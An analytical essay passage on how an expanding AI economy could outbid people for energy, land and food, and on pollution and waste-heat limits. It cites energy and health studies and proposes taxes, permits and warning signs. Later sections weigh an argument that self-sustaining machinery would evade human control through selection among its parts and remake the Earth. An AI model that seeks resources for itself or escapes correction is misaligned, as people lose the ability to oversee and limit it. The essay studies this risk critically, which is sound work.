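AI agents in a simulation can buy computing power without taking anything from people outside it, but real data centres need land, electricity and water, which people need too. An expanding AI economy could outbid people for these resources. Its pollution could also harm the air, water and climate, which prices don't protect. Outbidding mostly hurts people poorer than the machines' owners, while pollution can hurt anyone, including the owners.

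### Outbidding people for food and power

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, thinks comparative advantage could let people keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. In his example, the same computing power can do either a doctor's appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. It still makes sense to use the human doctor, because using the AI for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering.

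This works because AI needs compute and people don't. Smith allows an exception if making more compute takes only energy. People need energy for heating, manufactured goods and food, so AI's owners could bid up its price until most people couldn't afford to live. Horses lost out to motor vehicles in a similar way, because city land and their keepers' time had more profitable uses. Smith also mentions the Indian famine of the late 1800s, which cash crops grown for distant buyers are thought to have made worse. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he called this exception the real economic danger of AI.

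Fortune (2026) reports a similar condition in a Yale economist's work. In that work, average wages are higher after AGI if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, but may not be if land or energy is also scarce.

Suppose a hectare of farmland yields 5 tonnes of wheat a year, which sells for $200 a tonne and costs $600 to grow. The landowner makes $400. If an AI firm offers $2,000 a year to put solar panels there, the landowner will keep growing wheat only if the price rises to $520 a tonne. Someone who eats 200 kilograms a year then pays $104 instead of $40, which most people could manage. If the firm offers $100,000, wheat has to sell for about $20,000 a tonne. The same 200 kilograms then cost about $4,000, and people who earn less than that go hungry.

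Smith doubts that energy will be the only bottleneck, because chip factories are expensive. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb, the cost of a factory doubles every four years. Scarce chips would limit how much electricity AI firms can use, but the firms would still be willing to pay for it. Suppose a server costs $30,000, lasts five years and draws one kilowatt. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $700 a year, compared with $6,000 a year for the hardware. If the price of electricity rose tenfold, the server's total cost would only about double, while a household's electricity bill would rise tenfold.

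### How much data centres use now

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the most widely used estimates of data centres' electricity use. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts it at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, up 17% in a year. Use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. Data centres accounted for about 1.7% of world electricity consumption, which was 28,600 TWh according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3%.

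Data centres would also need little land and water on a world scale. Solar farms averaging 10 watts per square metre would cover about 5,500 square kilometres to supply all 485 TWh, a square 75 kilometres on each side. If each kilowatt-hour consumed a litre of water, the total would be about half a cubic kilometre a year, enough to irrigate roughly 100,000 hectares at 5,000 cubic metres per hectare. Local effects can be much larger because data centres cluster. In Virginia, they use more than a fifth of the state's electricity.

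The demand in these figures comes from companies that people own. The IEA says the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and that major AI providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. Future growth depends partly on what investors expect to earn. If customers and investors stopped paying, the owners would have little reason to keep the servers running.

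Data centres often start with a larger grid connection than they need, which is the closest thing to resource-seeking in the IEA's account. People make that decision, usually because they expect to expand. But AI businesses could outbid people for land and energy even if AI systems don't seek resources for themselves, so human ownership alone doesn't protect people who own no shares.

### What has happened to household power bills

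New demand can lower or raise the price of electricity. Suppose a utility has fixed grid costs of $500 million a year and sells 10 TWh, so customers pay 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for the grid and another 5 cents for fuel. If a data centre buys an extra 2 TWh, the fixed costs are spread over 12 TWh and the price falls from 10 cents to about 9.2. But if the extra demand also raises the wholesale price by a cent, everyone pays about 10.2 cents.

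In the United States, the saving seems to have been larger until recently. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that a 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 0.4%. Data centres might choose states where power is getting cheaper, so Watten and colleagues looked only at growth they could predict from the length of interstate highway planned in each state in 1947. That plan predicts data-centre growth rather weakly, and it may have affected electricity prices in other ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Watten and colleagues warn that supply constraints could reverse the effect.

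Data centres may already be raising electricity bills in the region served by PJM, the grid operator for Pennsylvania and several other eastern states. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations for being available. Its independent market monitor estimates that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the charges from the latest auction, and for $29.4 billion over the last four, according to Utility Dive. Edwards reports in *Pennsylvania’s Largest Utility Company Raising Prices Due to Data Centers* that a typical household's bill would rise by $8.91 a month, or about 5.4%, from December 2026. The utility blamed power-station closures as well as rising demand.

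*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 announced projects in Texas, which would draw up to 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In its main case, household electricity costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in summer, or about $11 a month for a home that uses 700 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of this, and new transmission lines for the rest. Developers may never build some of the projects, but even a quarter of the planned capacity would cause well over half of the increase in wholesale prices.

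A higher bill is an absolute loss for households whose incomes don't rise with it, but the loss is small compared with the starvation in Smith's exception. It also depends on rules that governments can change. Fortune (2026) reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's contrasted PJM with other US markets, where large new users must sign contracts that cover the cost of new generation over time.

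### Pollution that nobody pays for

Building gas plants next to the data centres reduces the increase in Zhou and colleagues' model to 0.92 cents, but it may also expose people nearby to more pollution. A 2026 paper states its finding in its title, *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center created a cross-state air pollution hotspot*. Diesel backup generators also emit nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and fine particles (*Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, 2026). The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts to data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

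Power stations on the ordinary grid do harm too. *Data centers linked to hundreds of premature US deaths* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate by Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers that data centres' electricity use contributed to 650 premature deaths in 2023. That was 5.3% of all US deaths linked to electricity generation, although data centres used only 3.8% of the electricity. Nebraska and Iowa had some of the highest death rates, and rates were also high in several states with few data centres. The pollution can affect communities far from the facilities (MIT Climate Portal, *Study reveals data centers’ long-distance damage to air quality*).

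These deaths are an absolute loss and an externality. If each death is valued at $10 million, they cost roughly $6.5 billion. Data centres in the United States used about 160 TWh in 2023, if total generation was about 4,200 TWh, so a tax of about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour would cover that cost. It would add about 5% to the yearly cost of the server in the earlier example.

The owners could clearly afford to pay and still profit from AI, so a lack of profit doesn't explain why the harm continues. For the same reason, the tax wouldn't reduce AI use much. It would have more effect on where the power comes from, since a company would switch to any clean supply that cost less than 4 cents extra.

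Governments can also weaken protections. *The Hidden Health Costs of AI Data Centers* (2026), from the advocacy group Environmental Protection Network, lists at least 30 US federal actions since January 2025 that the group says could raise health risks or shift costs onto households. It also cites a study that estimated the yearly health costs of data-centre pollution at $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion by 2028, not including the effects of weaker rules.

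Data centres' effect on the climate is still modest. The IEA projects that their emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2% of global emissions from electricity.

### The heat limit

Clean power solves air pollution, but nearly all the energy people use still ends up as heat. People use about 20 terawatts (TW), while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW from the Sun, so today's waste heat adds very little.

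At sixty times present energy use, the heat released would be 1,200 TW, or 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, that is about 2.4 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and, on the usual central estimate, eventually warms the planet by about 3°C. At the same ratio, 2.4 watts would cause about 1.8°C of warming, on top of the effect of greenhouse gases.

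*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) considers a much more extreme point, at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100°C. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so reaching this point would take about 22,000 times present energy use. The estimate ignores the greenhouse effect, which would lower this figure.

| Yearly growth in energy use | Years to 60 times present use | Years to 22,000 times |
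|---|---|---|
| 1% | 411 | 1,005 |
| 3% | 139 | 338 |
| 10% | 43 | 105 |
| 100% (doubling) | 6 | 14 |

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) similarly finds that a planet like Earth could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by 1% a year.

Efficiency postpones these dates only if it slows the growth in total energy use. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, yet data centres still used 17% more electricity in 2025. They use about 0.055 TW on average. If that grew by 17% a year, it would reach 1,200 TW in 64 years. At 50% a year, the rate for AI-focused centres, it would take 25 years. These are not forecasts, because chips, power equipment and money would all have to keep up. Energy use that doubled every year would probably require something like the self-copying factories in Critch's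 fastest story.

The amount of heat added also depends on the energy source. Fossil fuels and nuclear power, including fusion, add new heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, though they add some heat where they cover bright desert. But even with no gaps between them, panels averaging 40 watts per square metre would have to cover 30 million square kilometres, about the area of Africa, to supply 1,200 TW. An economy that used solar power to avoid the heat limit would therefore have to compete for land.

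Oxygen, which the companies in Critch's production web eventually use up, would last longer. Burning fuel at sixty times today's total energy use would consume about 0.24% of the atmosphere's oxygen a year, and the heat would become a serious problem long before the loss of oxygen did.

### Would machines remake the Earth to suit themselves?

The philosopher Forrest Landry and the AI safety organiser Remmelt Ellen argue that machinery able to sustain itself would make the Earth uninhabitable even if its designers had given it good goals. Ellen sets out the argument in *The Control Problem* and calls it substrate-needs convergence. It depends on selection among the parts of the machinery. The argument goes roughly like this:

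1. Parts wear out, so machinery that doesn't rely on people has to make replacements and run the mines, chemical plants and factories this requires.
2. The parts change over time as the machinery learns new code and builds new hardware.
3. Parts whose effects on their surroundings help them last or multiply become more common, whatever the designers intended.
4. No control system can detect, predict and correct enough of these effects to stop the process.
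5. Machines and people need different conditions, so the surroundings eventually become unfit for people.

Given how Ellen defines this machinery, its need for replacements is hard to dispute, though no such machinery exists yet. The claim about selection needs more support. A worn pump doesn't pass its wear on to the next pump, because the factory builds both from a stored design. A change can spread only if it gets into the designs, the software or the way the machinery decides what to build.

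In the discussion of a shorter version by Remmelt Ellen, a critic argues that a superintelligent AI could prevent this by having copies of its software constantly check each other and shut down any that had changed. Ellen replies that such checks work for simple copying errors, but not for mistakes by neural networks or unexpected interactions between automated factories. Changes that the checks can't detect also remain, as in Ely and Szentes's model.

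The argument depends most on the claim about control, which Ellen agrees is the main crux. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* divides the argument into nine steps and says that proving this one is beyond its scope. The paper compares a gas, whose pressure is easy to predict because the random movements of its molecules average out, with three bodies orbiting each other, where small errors in a prediction grow until it is useless. If the world is more like the orbiting bodies, an AI can't foresee the consequences of its actions.

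Limits on prediction make control harder, but they don't show that it is impossible, because controlling a system doesn't always require predicting it far ahead. Engineers steer spacecraft among several moons and planets by measuring the course and making small corrections. In the same way, owners could hold back harmful variants by regularly replacing random parts with trusted ones, as in the earlier example of reloading software, unless the parts resisted replacement.

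Another weakness in the final step is that machines could get the conditions they need without changing the environment people live in. Ellen points out that making chips requires heating silicon above 1,400°C, which would burn a human body, and that chips run best when very cold. But factories already keep such temperatures inside furnaces and refrigerators while people live nearby. A sealed building could also protect machines from damp or corrosive air, and would be much easier than changing the atmosphere.

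Selection would also be unlikely to favour machines that work to change a whole planet. A machine that spent a tenth of its energy making the air drier, to the equal benefit of all machines, would grow more slowly than machines that spent none. The change is much more likely as a by-product of something that helps the machine itself, as when cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen. The danger would then be pollution, which whoever controls the machinery could reduce with charges or bans.

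*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* gives a good reason to worry about what happens if nobody limits the AI economy's expansion. People who ruin their environment endanger themselves, so they have a reason to stop, but machines that can run without a biosphere don't have that reason. Overheating would eventually harm machines too, though they could probably tolerate much more of it than people.

Landry estimates that the whole process would take less than 500 years. He and Ellen cite how fast machines could reproduce and the existing technology they could reuse. They don't calculate how quickly harmful variants would overcome attempts to remove them. The heat calculation shows that steady growth could ruin the climate within such a period, but this supports a warning about growth more than a warning about uncontrollable parts.

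### What it would cost to keep the Earth habitable

Christiano considered it implausible that preserving a hospitable environment would become very expensive relative to the whole economy. That is easy to believe if the economy can expand beyond the Earth. The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an economy that used most of the rest would lose almost no energy by leaving the Earth alone.

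If most activity stays on Earth, it is harder to believe that protecting what people need would sacrifice only a tiny part of the economy. Suppose people limit energy use to sixty times today's level when firms would otherwise have raised it to 600 times. The economy would then use 90% less energy than it would have without the limit. People might still consider the limit worthwhile, and more efficient machines could produce a great deal with the remaining 10%, but the sacrifice wouldn't be tiny.

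A firm that limits its growth on Earth can also fall behind while industry is moving into space. If the economy doubles every year and one firm waits five years to expand off the Earth, competitors that expand on the ground will be 32 times as large by then. The firm might catch up later if growth on Earth had to stop, but its rivals could use their lead to buy up resources or influence governments. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest if everyone faces the same limit. It also depends on people keeping enough wealth or political power to insist on that limit, even if it would cost very little.

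### Whether industry would leave

In *The Limits to AIs*, the chemist Ugo Bardi expects AI to compete with people for land at first and then move into space. He compares the future boundary between land used by AI and land used by people to a treeline. Trees usually beat grass in competing for light, but they can't live high on a mountain, so grass survives there. Similarly, solar panels work best in deserts, while many people live in cloudier places. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40% of ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for people.

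Solar panels in space could receive about 1,360 watts of sunlight per square metre without interruption, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground, so each square metre would produce roughly seven times as much electricity. Putting panels in space would pay off once building, launching and maintaining one there cost less than seven times as much as building and maintaining one of the same size on Earth, assuming both lasted equally long and their electricity was equally useful. Data centres in orbit would also have to radiate their heat into space and survive damage from radiation.

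Better sites in space wouldn't make land on Earth worthless, though. A company that can profit in both places will use both. Bardi assumes that AI will concentrate limited materials where they yield the most energy, which would leave the Earth relatively undisturbed as long as materials stayed scarce. If machines could mine asteroids and build panels without limit, scarcity would protect the Earth less. The Earth's minerals could also keep machines here, and Bardi expects people to end up with few minerals left to mine and a lower level of technology.

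Timing could be just as important. Industry's energy use would reach sixty times the present level in 43 years at 10% annual growth, but in only six if it doubled every year. The companies would still need Earth's factories to build the first rockets, panels and orbital computers. Moving into space would protect people only if expanding there became cheaper than expanding on Earth before the damage on Earth was severe, or if governments stopped the expansion on Earth until it did.

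### Taxes and limits

Smith thinks most governments would restrict AI's use of energy, or tax its owners, if people's lives were at stake. The two measures could work very differently in a fast-growing economy. A tax of 4 cents per kilowatt-hour might lead companies to choose cleaner power today, but it would hardly matter to companies whose machines earned $10 from each kilowatt-hour. A limit on total use would still hold, because the price of a permit would rise until demand fell to the permitted amount.

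Permits could also give people an income. Suppose governments limited the world's energy use to 100 TW and sold permits for 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. They would raise about $44 trillion a year, enough to pay each of 8 billion people $5,500. Permits for an average person's present energy use would cost about $1,100. If the permit price rose, the payment to each person would rise by the same proportion, so AI firms couldn't price people out of energy just by bidding more for permits.

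This would work only if governments could measure energy use, punish companies that exceeded their permits, and share the money with everyone. Waste heat and carbon dioxide affect the whole planet, so a country that refused to join could attract industry and harm other countries. Local air pollution is easier to control, but even then a government may be reluctant to offend companies that pay much of its tax revenue. Land and water may also need separate rules to protect people from being outbid, since a limit on energy use doesn't stop someone from turning a farm into a mine.

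### Signs that the harm had begun

Higher electricity prices alone would not show that machines were taking what people need. Incomes might have risen faster, or a war might have made fuel expensive. Researchers would have stronger evidence of outbidding if, in places where automated firms were expanding:

- poorer households used less electricity, water or food than before because they could no longer afford it;
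- food production per person fell while landowners leased more farmland for energy or data centres;
- household supplies recovered when governments restricted the firms' purchases.

The most useful measures of pollution are total pollution and the deaths and illness per kilowatt-hour, including deaths far downwind. Both are needed because deaths per kilowatt-hour could halve while electricity use tripled, which would raise total deaths by 50%. For waste heat, researchers could track how fast total energy use is growing toward the sixtyfold level. Three or four years of growth near 100% would be a much more urgent warning than decades of growth near 2%.

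Evidence that AI was seeking resources for itself would be automated firms that kept buying land and power after their human customers had left and no person could collect the profits. If the firms that bought the most also grew fastest, and new firms copied them, selection would be spreading the behaviour. To test Landry and Ellen's argument, engineers could put known faults into an isolated automated factory and see whether the faults became more common over several generations of parts despite regular repairs.
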